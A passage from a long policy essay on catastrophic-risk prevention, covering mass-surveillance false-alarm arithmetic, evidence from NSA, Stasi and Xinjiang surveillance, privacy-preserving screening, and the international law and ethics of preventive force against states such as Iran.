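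Others expect defensive technology to keep pace, as the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues. If vaccines, masks and air filters worked well enough, a pathogen would not be a black ball. This argument implies that the hypothesis may be false, but does not address whether surveillance would be justified if it were true.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Defenders have to protect people everywhere against an attacker who needs to release a pathogen only once. Nielsen points out that such defences usually require a response from the whole of society, and that institutions move more slowly than technology. If AI speeds up the discovery of new dangers, defences could fall further behind.

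His example of a successful defence is fire safety. Societies rely more on building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire services, which limit what a fire can do, than on safer matches. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, or about 1.7% of its GDP. The $140 tags would take a smaller share of world GDP. Defending a whole society can therefore cost more than monitoring it, but people have accepted the expense of fire safety for generations, and it doesn't require them to be monitored by wearable cameras.

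Fire safety does involve some surveillance, since smoke alarms monitor buildings. Nielsen thinks other dangers will also require some kind of surveillance, and he wants it designed to protect people's rights without requiring them to trust whoever runs it. For example, some encryption methods let a company check a DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences without reading the order. He says nobody yet knows how to do this for surveillance in general.

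*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories. Wiping them leaves no archive for a later government to search. But whoever controls the monitors could still change what they look for, and could use them against the political opposition.

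## What mass surveillance catches and what it does to the people watched

Nearly everyone a universal surveillance system watches is innocent, so even a very accurate system will flag far more innocent people than plotters. Someone then has to decide what to do about each person flagged.

### A few plotters among billions

Suppose that 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion, or one in a million, are plotting mass destruction, and that a system watching everyone flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 8,118 plotters and miss 82. It would also flag about 8.2 million innocent people, so only about one in 1,000 flagged people would be a plotter.

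If π is the share of people who are plotters, s the share of plotters the system catches and f the share of innocent people it flags, the fraction of alarms that are true is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Because π is tiny, the share of alarms that are true depends almost entirely on f. For half the alarms to be true, the system could flag only about one innocent person in a million, a thousand times fewer than in the example.

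The usual remedy is to check the flagged people again with a different, more thorough test. Suppose each further check clears 99% of the innocent people who reach it but wrongly clears 5% of the plotters.

| After | Innocent people still suspected | Plotters still suspected | Plotters missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 8.2 million | 8,118 | 82 |
| Second check | 82,000 | 7,712 | 488 |
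| Third check | 820 | 7,327 | 873 |

After the third check, nine out of ten suspects are plotters, which is better than most police investigations could achieve. But the system now misses 11% of plotters instead of 1%. In the earlier example of a 63% yearly risk, stopping nine attempts in ten was far from enough. The table assumes the checks make independent mistakes. A vaccine researcher who buys unusual chemicals may look suspicious at every check, so later checks would clear fewer innocent people than the table shows.

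AI makes each check cheaper. If a person needs an hour to review an alarm, reviewing one round of 8.2 million alarms would take about 4,600 people a year of work each. If an AI system can do each review for 10 cents, the round costs $820,000. The operator could then afford a more sensitive first screening that flags 1% of innocent people and misses only eight plotters. After the same second check, the system would miss 418 plotters in total instead of 488, but 820,000 innocent people would still be under suspicion instead of 82,000. The operator would still have to decide how many more innocent people it is willing to put under suspicion to catch each additional plotter.

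### Looking for terrorists in data

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials considered searching commercial and government records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jonas and Harper argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail. Companies that look for credit card fraud can train their models on thousands of known cases a year, while terrorist attacks are rare and each is different. Without a pattern to look for, a computer can only flag unusual people, and a terrorist can avoid that by behaving normally.

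Some have argued that investigators should start from known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers were already suspects. One was listed in the San Diego phone book, and other hijackers shared addresses, credit cards and a frequent flyer number.

One of Jonas and Harper's examples is less damning than they suggest. Shortly after the attacks, the owner of a data company searched his records for people who seemed likely to be terrorists, partly by looking for Muslims. He produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. More than 99% of the list was wrong, as Jonas and Harper stress, but a person on it was about 60,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a random American resident, and the FBI could have investigated 1,200 people. Their better objection is that he built the list when everyone already knew who had attacked and how.

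Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, replied to them in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale said that investigators could look for the more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft or buying weapons. Real systems also screen in stages and use links between people, so an accomplice missed at the first stage may be found through someone who was flagged there.

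*Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) simulated a mass surveillance system for finding terrorists. The imaginary population had 1,000 five-person groups, of which 2% were terrorist cells. A first pass gave everyone a suspicion score, and a second averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them. Innocent people with high scores usually had low-scoring contacts, and terrorists with low scores usually had high-scoring ones, so the second pass was more accurate at every threshold. In another version, the system needed the full records of only about 10% of people to reach moderately high accuracy.

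But cells were far more common in the simulation than plotters are likely to be in reality, and Jensen and colleagues found that the method gave almost no advantage against terrorists who had no contact with one another. Taipale's defence likewise relied on the fact that attacks large enough to threaten a country still required organization. Bostrom's case for universal surveillance concerns a world in which a lone person could carry out such an attack with an easily made weapon, leaving the second pass no accomplices to find.

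Collecting more data can also make screening worse. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) considers a system that checks 1,000 indicators, such as visits to suspicious places, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator. Matching 15 particular indicators by chance is practically impossible, but there are so many possible combinations of 15 that the system flags about 226 innocent people per million. By the same formula, doubling the number of indicators without raising the threshold would flag about 83,000 per million.

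The operator could bring false alarms back below their old level by raising the threshold to 24 matches. Plotters would have to leave more traces before the system flagged them, though with twice as many indicators they might well do so. Pollanen's model covers only innocent people, so it can't be used to judge whether the extra data would be worth having.

False alarms can fall very unequally. People whose neighbourhood or work makes them twice as likely to match each indicator would be about 370 times as likely to reach 15 matches. Poor and heavily policed districts would therefore produce a very large share of the innocent suspects, even if everyone faced the same threshold.

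### What American programmes caught

From 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies, but not what people said. Analysts who suspected that a number was linked to terrorism could look up its contacts, then those people's contacts, and then the contacts of that third group. If everyone called 100 different people, a single search would reach about a million.

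Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The intelligence agencies defended their surveillance with 54 examples of its success, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to classified files, examined all 12 for its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). In seven cases, the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots, nearly always duplicating what the FBI had found by other means. In the other five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts. The records arguably identified one unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist group and was not planning an attack. The Board knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover or disrupt a plot.

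Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the records with the phone companies until a court approved a search. Even so, 14 court orders in 2018 brought in more than 434 million records involving 19 million phone numbers. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020), the new programme contributed to 15 intelligence reports in four years. Two gave the FBI information it lacked, and one of those led it to open an investigation. The phone companies also kept sending faulty data, which sometimes caused the NSA to request the records of the wrong people. The agency suspended the programme in early 2019.

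Section 702, a surveillance law from 2008, has a better record. It lets the government collect the messages of chosen foreigners abroad, about 350,000 people in 2025. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) credits it with helping to stop an attack on a concert in Europe and one on American infrastructure. The intelligence agencies supplied most of the report's examples. The Board's staff wrote the report, and the Board could not vote on it because it had only one member left. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes doubts about the Board's independence.

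The most disputed part of Section 702 is the FBI's warrantless searches of the collected messages for information about Americans. In 2023, when the Board still had enough members to vote, it found that the government had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall (Fortune, 2023). The 2026 staff report rates the searches more highly.

There is also evidence of misuse. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, quotes the Board's 2023 finding that searches related to civil unrest broke the rules tens of thousands of times in about a year. In 2014, by contrast, the Board had judged Section 702 a poor tool for repressing domestic dissent. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the FBI's searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The staff report expresses concern that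 some agents now avoid useful searches for fear of being punished for a mistake.

The comparison favours Jonas and Harper's advice to start from known suspects, but it is rough because Section 702 captures the content of messages and the phone programme did not. Starting from suspects also works poorly against someone who has never come to anyone's attention.

### What AI monitoring can do now

These programmes mostly recorded who was in contact with whom. An AI system could read every message and watch every camera, so it might recognise someone building a weapon instead of guessing from phone calls who intends to. Jonas and Harper's point about missing examples also matters less, because a modern model can look for behaviour from a description and does not need thousands of past attacks as examples. But many steps in making a weapon look like ordinary laboratory work, and the arithmetic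 of false alarms is unchanged.

AI is already very good at matching faces to a list. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition. They reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts, or about three per million faces. In the example of the 8,200 plotters, half the alarms would be true at close to that rate. Eight of the ten people wrongly identified were black. The figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed, and matching a face to a photograph is much easier than recognising a plot.

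Language models can also match pseudonymous online accounts to real people. In the best result from a February 2026 paper by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues, the models identified 68% of the people, and 90% of the matches they made were correct. The best older method identified almost nobody at that accuracy. A government could use the same technique to find an extortionist or an anonymous critic.

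Companies that sell access to AI models monitor their users too, but they may catch misuse only after it has done harm. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had caught hackers using its Claude model against about 30 organisations, and that it believed they were working for the Chinese state. It banned their accounts, but they had already broken into a few of their targets.

In the other case, a person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. In June 2025, OpenAI had flagged this user's conversations about violence and banned the account. Employees considered telling the police but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent plan. Reporting every such user would have caught this one, but would also have sent the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

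### What people stop reading

Surveillance can change people's behaviour even if nobody acts on what it records. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected the phone programme to discourage lawful activity, such as talking to journalists, but had no measurements of this effect.

In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared how often people viewed 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "jihad", before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. His data ran from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before the disclosures, then dropped suddenly by 20% to 30%, depending on how he measured them, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop.

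The timing and the comparison articles make surveillance a likely cause, though changes in the news can also affect how many people read about terrorism. Penney counted page views without knowing who the readers were, and some may have found the same information elsewhere. But reading about terrorism in an encyclopedia is legal and useful to voters. These readers had only learned that the government might be watching, so a camera worn around the neck could have a much larger effect.

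### Informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 189,000 informers in 1989, roughly one for every 90 people. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) studied what happened after East Germany ceased to exist in 1990. Counties with many informers may already have differed from others, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's district offices had some freedom to decide how many informers to recruit, so they spied more heavily on some places than on otherwise similar ones.

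More spying in East Germany before 1990 led to less trust in strangers and public institutions long after reunification. People from more heavily spied-on counties also had lower incomes, were more often unemployed and were less likely to run their own businesses. Lichter and colleagues think lost trust is part of the reason, since people who distrust strangers make fewer deals with them.

Because the study compares places within East Germany, it can miss harm that surveillance did to the whole country. It is also about spying by colleagues, neighbours and friends. Cameras and software don't require anyone to betray a friend, so they might do less damage to trust between people. This reasoning applies less to trust in the state.

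### Facial recognition and Xinjiang

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman (2023) combined records of nearly three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. They found that local police bought more facial recognition technology in the months after unrest.

People protest more on fine days, so the study used weather to test whether the surveillance technology reduced unrest. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This evidence is indirect, because those places may also have hired more police or censored more. Still, it suggests that cameras that might catch a bomber also make it harder to protest against whoever owns them.

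Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs in western China, shows what can happen when police act on alarms with few further checks. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used there. The app fed a central system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. The app directed officers to investigate people for reasons such as using too much electricity, avoiding their neighbours or having foreign messaging software on their phones.

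According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Police sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to detention camps that the government called training centres, and placed another 706 under criminal detention. Given what the app counted as suspicious, most of these people were probably not dangerous. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

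China's government says its policies ended a series of terrorist attacks in the region, and attacks did become much rarer after 2016. But a government that locks up a large share of a population's young men would probably reduce attacks even if it chose them at random, so the decline is poor evidence that the platform could identify terrorists. The platform also treated ordinary religious practice as a warning sign, so it was never just a tool against terrorism.

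### Less crime

Surveillance prevents some crime. In 2019, Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on security cameras and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks. Cameras reduced theft from vehicles and other property crime but had no clear effect on violence.

Stronger evidence comes from Denmark, which began adding many more criminal suspects to its DNA database in 2005. Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø (2021) compared people charged just before and after the change. Being in the database cut the chance of another conviction within a year by up to 42%, even though it also made the police more likely to catch those who reoffended.

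Both measures work largely by making offenders afraid of being caught. That fear would not stop Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, but a fall in ordinary crime would give voters a reason to accept a universal system.

### Answering one question and no others

A bomb-sniffing dog can tell the police whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues (2020) call this "structured transparency". The people who run a system decide in advance who may learn what, and the system reveals nothing else.

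Computers can do something similar with secret lists. Suppose the police want to know whether anyone on their list of suspects is on an airline's flight, but neither side will show its list to the other:

1. Each side turns every name on its list into a large number x by the same public method.
2. The airline raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the police raise theirs to a secret power b. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed large prime, which makes the step practically impossible to reverse.
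3. They exchange the results, and each side applies its own secret power to the other's numbers.
4. A name on both lists now gives the same number twice, because (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a. The police learn which of their suspects are on the flight and nothing about the other passengers.

Screening that reveals only the answer to one question works well when the question is precise and can be answered by checking a list, as in Nielsen's example of screening DNA orders without reading them. Whether someone is planning mass murder is much harder to determine, because no list contains the answer. An AI system could read a person's messages in a sealed computer and report only whether the messages look dangerous, but the police would then have to investigate, and they would learn much more than the system reported.

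A system that permits unlimited questions protects nobody's privacy, even if each one is harmless on its own. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 33 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one person among 8.2 billion.

The people being watched also have to trust the list of what the system searches for. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photographs that users uploaded to its cloud storage against a database of known child abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until about 30 photographs matched. Critics replied that a government could order Apple to add other pictures, such as political cartoons, and users would have no way to tell. Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Independent auditors could inspect such a list if the government let them, which depends on who controls the system.

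Even an imperfect system would protect most people's privacy if it showed officials only the people it flagged. In the first screening of 8.2 billion people, it would hide 99.9% of the innocent from officials, but the other 8.2 million would still have to explain themselves.

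## Who may lawfully and legitimately disarm others

International law rarely gives a state the right to disarm another, even when it has the power to. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against any state. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The Security Council can also authorize force to deal with a threat to peace, but this takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States.

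Because the ban covers threats, a state that threatens to attack unless it gets concessions usually breaks the law before it attacks. The threatened state still has to wait for an armed attack, or something close to one, before using force.

These rules apply to states, so a company that sabotaged a rival's data centre could not claim self-defence under the UN Charter, however dangerous it thought the rival's AI was. Its managers could go to prison. A government that ordered the sabotage, or used an AI system to carry it out, would be responsible for it.

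### How close an attack has to be

In December 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the standard, and lawyers still use it to judge whether a state may strike first.

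Lawyers disagree about when Article 51 of the UN Charter allows force in self-defence. According to Middle East Eye, the legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes three positions. Some lawyers allow force only after an attack has occurred, others also allow it against an imminent attack, and a minority would allow it against threats that may develop later, a view most international lawyers consider untenable.

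The US National Security Strategy of September 2002 warned that terrorists and "rogue states" might use weapons that were easy to hide and could be used without warning. It promised to act preemptively "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". An attack that might come anywhere at any time is not imminent in Daniel Webster's sense. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, objects that the strategy claimed a right to prevention under the less controversial name of preemption.

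The United States did not rely on that claim in its legal justification for invading Iraq. It argued instead that Iraq had broken a Security Council ceasefire resolution, as Brian Finucane, who used to help draft such justifications, notes in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026).

In December 2004 a High-level Panel appointed by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, answered the American strategy. It accepted force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response was proportionate. It said a state that feared a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. The Panel rejected unilateral preventive force because "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It said that if the Council refused, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later.

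That last argument is weaker than it looks. Even if an attack is years away, there may be only weeks in which anyone can prevent it, for example before a government moves its uranium into a mountain. The procedure also favours the permanent members, since the United States could veto a Council resolution authorizing its own disarmament and Iran could not.

### The case for the strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States defended their June 2025 strikes in letters to the Security Council. According to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025), the two states relied on anticipatory self-defence and the collective defence of Israel.

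Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, examines this case in Articles of War's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He replaces Webster's "instant" with a test he first proposed in 2003. A state may strike first if its opponent is able to attack, has irrevocably committed to attacking, and will soon be impossible to stop. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and unlawful.

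Schmitt thought lawyers could reasonably argue either way about Israel's strikes. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, and Iran might have hidden a finished bomb deep underground. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one, and Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet two days after the bombing began. Schmitt could find that Iran was able to attack only by counting a weapon it might soon acquire. Defenders of the operation in the legal journal JUSTICE reply that no critic has offered a credible alternative that would have removed the threat with less harm. The talks were an alternative, though nobody knows whether they would have worked.

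The American argument changed in 2026, when the U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* disclaimed any reliance on imminence. It argues that Iran, Israel and the United States were already in an armed conflict that the ceasefire of June 2025 had only paused, so the United States did not have to justify resuming its attacks. Corn, in *You Bet This Is a War of Choice, Just Not America’s*, also argues that an existing right of self-defence continues until hostilities end.

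Finucane had criticized an earlier version of this argument in March. The law on how states fight is separate from the law on whether they may resort to force at all. Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that did not make its 2022 invasion lawful. The American defence secretary had also said that the June 2025 strikes ended the war.

If other governments accepted the State Department's theory, a state that once had grounds to fight could bomb the same opponent for years without showing that each new round was necessary, which would give legal cover to "mowing the grass". The department adds that the size of the threat would justify the attacks even if it had to show necessity again, but that argument depends on the evidence about what Iran was about to do.

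Most lawyers considered the February 2026 attack on Iran unlawful. AALEP's *Letter of Over 100 International Law Experts on Iran War* reproduces a statement by US-based specialists that it clearly violated the UN Charter. Iran was still bound by the law when it responded. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) distinguishes Iran's missile attacks on American bases in the Gulf, which could count as self-defence, from its drone attacks on a gas complex and a hotel in countries that had not attacked it.

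### What governments tolerated

Governments were more forgiving of the 2026 attack on Iran than lawyers were. Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and Germany's chancellor said that this was no time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy denied that it was legal, and China and Russia condemned it. In 1981, by contrast, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

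The Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggest in *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (Just Security, 2026) that many governments saw the attack on Iran as illegal but legitimate, as they had seen NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo. Iran's government had massacred thousands of protesters the month before, and the Security Council had failed for years to contain it. Shany and Cohen consider this reasoning dangerous because any leader can claim a moral reason to ignore the law. A reply by Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton, *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (Just Security, 2026), calls the attack a war of aggression.

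Fear may also explain some of the mild reactions. Hamilton points out in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) that President Trump had threatened tariffs and worse against countries that opposed him, and that Europe depends on American protection against Russia. When objecting is too risky for a government, its approval or silence is poor evidence that an attack is legitimate, and that evidence gets weaker as the attacking power becomes more dominant.

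### Killing people who have done nothing yet

The philosopher Michael Walzer finds Webster's test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he allows a first strike against a "sufficient threat". The opponent must show an intent to injure and be actively preparing to do so, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. His example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops near the border and closed a strait to Israeli ships.

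An extortionist comes closer to meeting Walzer's conditions than a state that arms without making demands. Someone who demands money for not releasing a pathogen has announced an intent to injure, though a conditional one, while a government that says it will use its weapons only if attacked has not. Walzer's test therefore allows a dominant power to do much more after a threatener has made a demand than before, when most preventive methods are meant to work.

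In McMahan's view, people become liable to defensive force by being responsible for an unjust threat. Planning or firmly intending an attack is enough. He thinks bluffing may be enough too, so an extortionist with an empty vial might have no right to complain if his victim struck first. McMahan contrasts these cases with a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer. Society might be justified in confining the child, but it would still wrong him and owe him compensation, because he has done nothing to lose his rights.

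Preventive war mostly kills people other than the leaders who are planning an attack. Its victims include soldiers who may know nothing about the plans, some of them conscripts who would have left the army before any attack took place. McMahan concludes that preventive war could be just in principle but hardly ever is in practice.

The Osirak raid is one of his best candidates for a just preventive attack, partly because he believes it killed nobody. It actually killed eleven people, and inspectors were monitoring the reactor, so the example is weaker than he thought. His objection has much less force against malware that only breaks centrifuges, and almost none against refusing to sell someone chips.

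### If waiting could cost millions of lives

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, will reply that the rights of a few hundred conscripts cannot outweigh millions of lives. McMahan partly agrees, and would allow an exception to the ban on attacking innocent people if the consequences of not fighting, judged impartially, would be disastrous.

The reply assumes that waiting is very dangerous. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* (2004), Record doubted this about states, writing that no rogue state had ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy capable of devastating retaliation. That is a good argument for deterring governments, but Record thought deterrence inadequate against fanatical terrorist groups.

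Even someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to reject a general right of preventive war. The philosopher David Luban (2016, first published in 2004) judges the rule permitting such wars rather than each war separately. Any right that one state claims is available to others. If two rivals may each attack whenever the other becomes more dangerous, each has to fear a lawful attack and has more reason to strike first. Luban concludes that a general permission would make wars too frequent and too routine.

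As a hypothetical example, suppose a general permission raises the yearly chance of war from 1% to 3% in each of 20 pairs of rivals. That adds an average of 0.4 wars a year. If each war kills 100,000 people, the permission causes an average of 40,000 deaths a year. It is worthwhile only if it lowers, by more than 0.4 percentage points, the yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten million people.

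Very high stakes do not automatically favour attacking, because a war may itself lead someone to use the weapon. Without that danger, a cut of 0.004 points in the yearly risk of catastrophe would seem to be enough if the feared attack would kill a billion people. But if one in 100 of the extra wars led to the weapon's use, the permission would add 0.4 points to the yearly risk, and it would have to prevent more than that to be worth having.

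Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing capacity to do harm. He excludes threats to a country's prosperity and threats that do not arise from the target's deliberate actions, because otherwise the exception would justify too many wars. His rule would forbid attacking a rival merely because its economy was growing, although such an attack can benefit the attacker in the bargaining model.

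The exception still requires someone to decide who is a rogue. McMahan notes that the Bush administration based its case for self-defence on Iraq's supposed weapons, its past wars and its threats against the United States. Critics pointed out that the United States also had such weapons, had fought recent wars and habitually threatened others. Its leaders thought their threats were just, but most governments believe the same about their own threats.

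### Weapons that give no warning

The imminence test is a proxy for whether an attack is very likely and whether only force can stop it. When armies took weeks to mobilize, both usually became clear at about the same time. An attack with a pathogen or a hidden missile may give no sign until it is too late to stop it.

McMahan uses an example to show that defence can be necessary before an attack is imminent. A man will be temporarily paralysed from next week. His enemy has written a detailed plan to kill him while he is helpless, and the police refuse to believe him. The attack is not imminent, but waiting would leave him unable to defend himself. If imminence means only that little time remains, it is the wrong test for this case and for many modern weapons.

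Schmitt's alternative depends directly on the two facts, but it has a serious weakness. A declining power can say that its last chance is about to pass whenever an opponent is arming. The only restraint left is then the requirement that the opponent be committed to attacking, which is the hardest fact to establish. In *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (Articles of War, 2025), Schmitt would also let a state act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater. Taken to its limit, this gives the same result as the earlier example of a thousand laboratories, where a large enough feared loss justified attacking even those the detector had cleared. A usable rule needs a minimum standard of evidence that does not fall as the feared harm grows.

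McMahan says an infallible "intentionometer" would profoundly change the morality of prevention. An AI system that read a government's internal messages would come closest to one. But a government consists of many people who disagree and may change their minds, and other countries would have to trust the dominant power's account of what its system had found.

The problem is easier inside a state, because conspiring to make a weapon is already a crime and police can arrest the plotters before an attack is near. If the plotters are abroad, the dominant power needs the help of the government there, or a reason to act without it.

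### Permission with penalties

In 2004 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to allow some preventive force without letting each state be its own judge. A state that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree that an impartial body would later review what the attackers had found and how they had behaved. The attackers would have to compensate the victims if the danger turned out not to be real. If it was real, Council members that had opposed the action might have to share its costs.

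Buchanan and Keohane considered keeping the UN Security Council veto, removing it for decisions about preventive force, or letting a coalition of democracies decide if the Council was deadlocked. Under all three options, the interests of people in the target country would count as well as those of the attackers.

The penalty matters because it changes how much evidence an attacker needs. In the earlier calculation, an attack paid when q × s × L > C, where q was the probability that the target was arming. Let F be the penalty for attacking an innocent target, and r the chance that the attacker would actually have to pay it. The attack now pays when

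q × s × L > C + (1 − q) × r × F

With L at 100, s at 90% and C at 5, the attacker needed a suspicion of only 5.6%. If it is certain to face a penalty of 50 for a mistake, it needs 39%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone could impose that penalty, it needs 10.5%, and if nobody can punish it, it again needs only 5.6%.

A dominant power could partly solve this by putting the money beyond its own reach, such as by depositing it with several other governments before the attack. It could also depend on allies' bases and let those allies withdraw access if the review went badly. Both arrangements work only if someone else remains strong enough to refuse the dominant power. Otherwise, it could stop following the rules whenever it liked.

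The review may also be impossible. The strikes of June 2025 ended inspectors' access to Iran's bombed sites, so no impartial body can now establish how close Iran had been to a weapon. An attacker may never be found to have been wrong if it destroys the evidence or provokes its target into hiding it.

### Watching people who have no vote

Surveillance of foreigners raises the same questions, though it does less harm. No treaty places a general ban on governments spying on one another's citizens, but a government would need another country's consent to make people there wear a surveillance tag. The United States does not accept that its main treaty obligation to respect privacy applies to people abroad. Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners outside Germany.

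Being watched harms a person much less than being locked up like McMahan's five-year-old, so a smaller danger could justify surveillance. By McMahan's reasoning, the watcher would still owe something to the innocent people it harmed, such as compensation for someone who lost a job or a visa because it wrongly flagged them. Luban's point about general rules applies too, since a rule that lets every government watch every foreigner gives each person almost 200 potential watchers.

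Elections are a weak check on a government's power to monitor and disarm people in other countries. If the United States ran a worldwide surveillance system, about 96% of the people it watched would live elsewhere. American voters would get some of the protection but face few of the false alarms, so they would have little reason to demand that the government reduce them.

Foreigners could instead have access to a court. In 2022 President Biden created a review body for complaints from people in approved countries, but it belongs to the executive branch, and a president can abolish it by order. Buchanan and Keohane's standard would require reviewers whom the watching government could not dismiss, some of them chosen by the countries under surveillance.

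### Keeping the weapons one forbids

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars all other members from having them. Record calls it a bargain between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The have-nots got help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the haves would eventually disarm, but all five still have their weapons more than half a century later.

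There is a reasonable argument for such an unequal rule. If each nuclear state has an independent 0.5% chance per year of starting a nuclear war, the yearly risk is 4.4% with nine such states and 14% with thirty. Limiting the number of nuclear states therefore benefits even the countries that have to go without the weapons. But it does not follow that the present nuclear states are the right ones to have them, or that they may use force to stop others from acquiring them.

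A state's consent to a treaty provides part of the missing justification for disarming it. Iran joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was in breach of its obligations when Israel attacked. Israel never joined, so the nuclear weapons it is widely believed to have do not violate it. But the treaty does not give any state, member or not, a right to enforce it by bombing.

A power dominant in AI would have no comparable treaty behind it. It may refuse to export its own chips or models, because a state can usually decide what it sells. Forbidding others to build their own claims much more authority. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States at least offered to give up its bombs once controls were working. A dominant power that intends to keep its systems permanently cannot offer that equality. It would have to persuade the countries it wants to disarm that they are safer under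 its monopoly than with weapons of their own, and let them refuse if they do not believe it.

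## Concentrated power and assurances to the disarmed

A country that gives up its weapons loses the means to resist the dominant power as well as to threaten it. If the dominant power later wants a port, a tribute or a change of government, the disarmed country can do little except make itself hard to occupy. Very unequal encounters have ended badly for the weaker side before. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that carried armies across oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them.

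### From disarming people to ruling them

People without heavy weapons have often resisted their rulers through strikes, protests and secret movements. Surveillance good enough to catch a lone plotter would expose these much more easily, since a strike requires thousands of people to talk to one another. A government with such a system could arrest the few dozen people most likely to start a strike.

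Surveillance has not always kept rulers in power, though. They also need many people to carry out their orders, and any of those people may refuse. East Germany still had its 189,000 informers when its government lost control in the autumn of 1989. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and soldiers sent to stop them did not fire. In Moscow two years later, elite troops refused coup leaders' orders to storm the Russian parliament.

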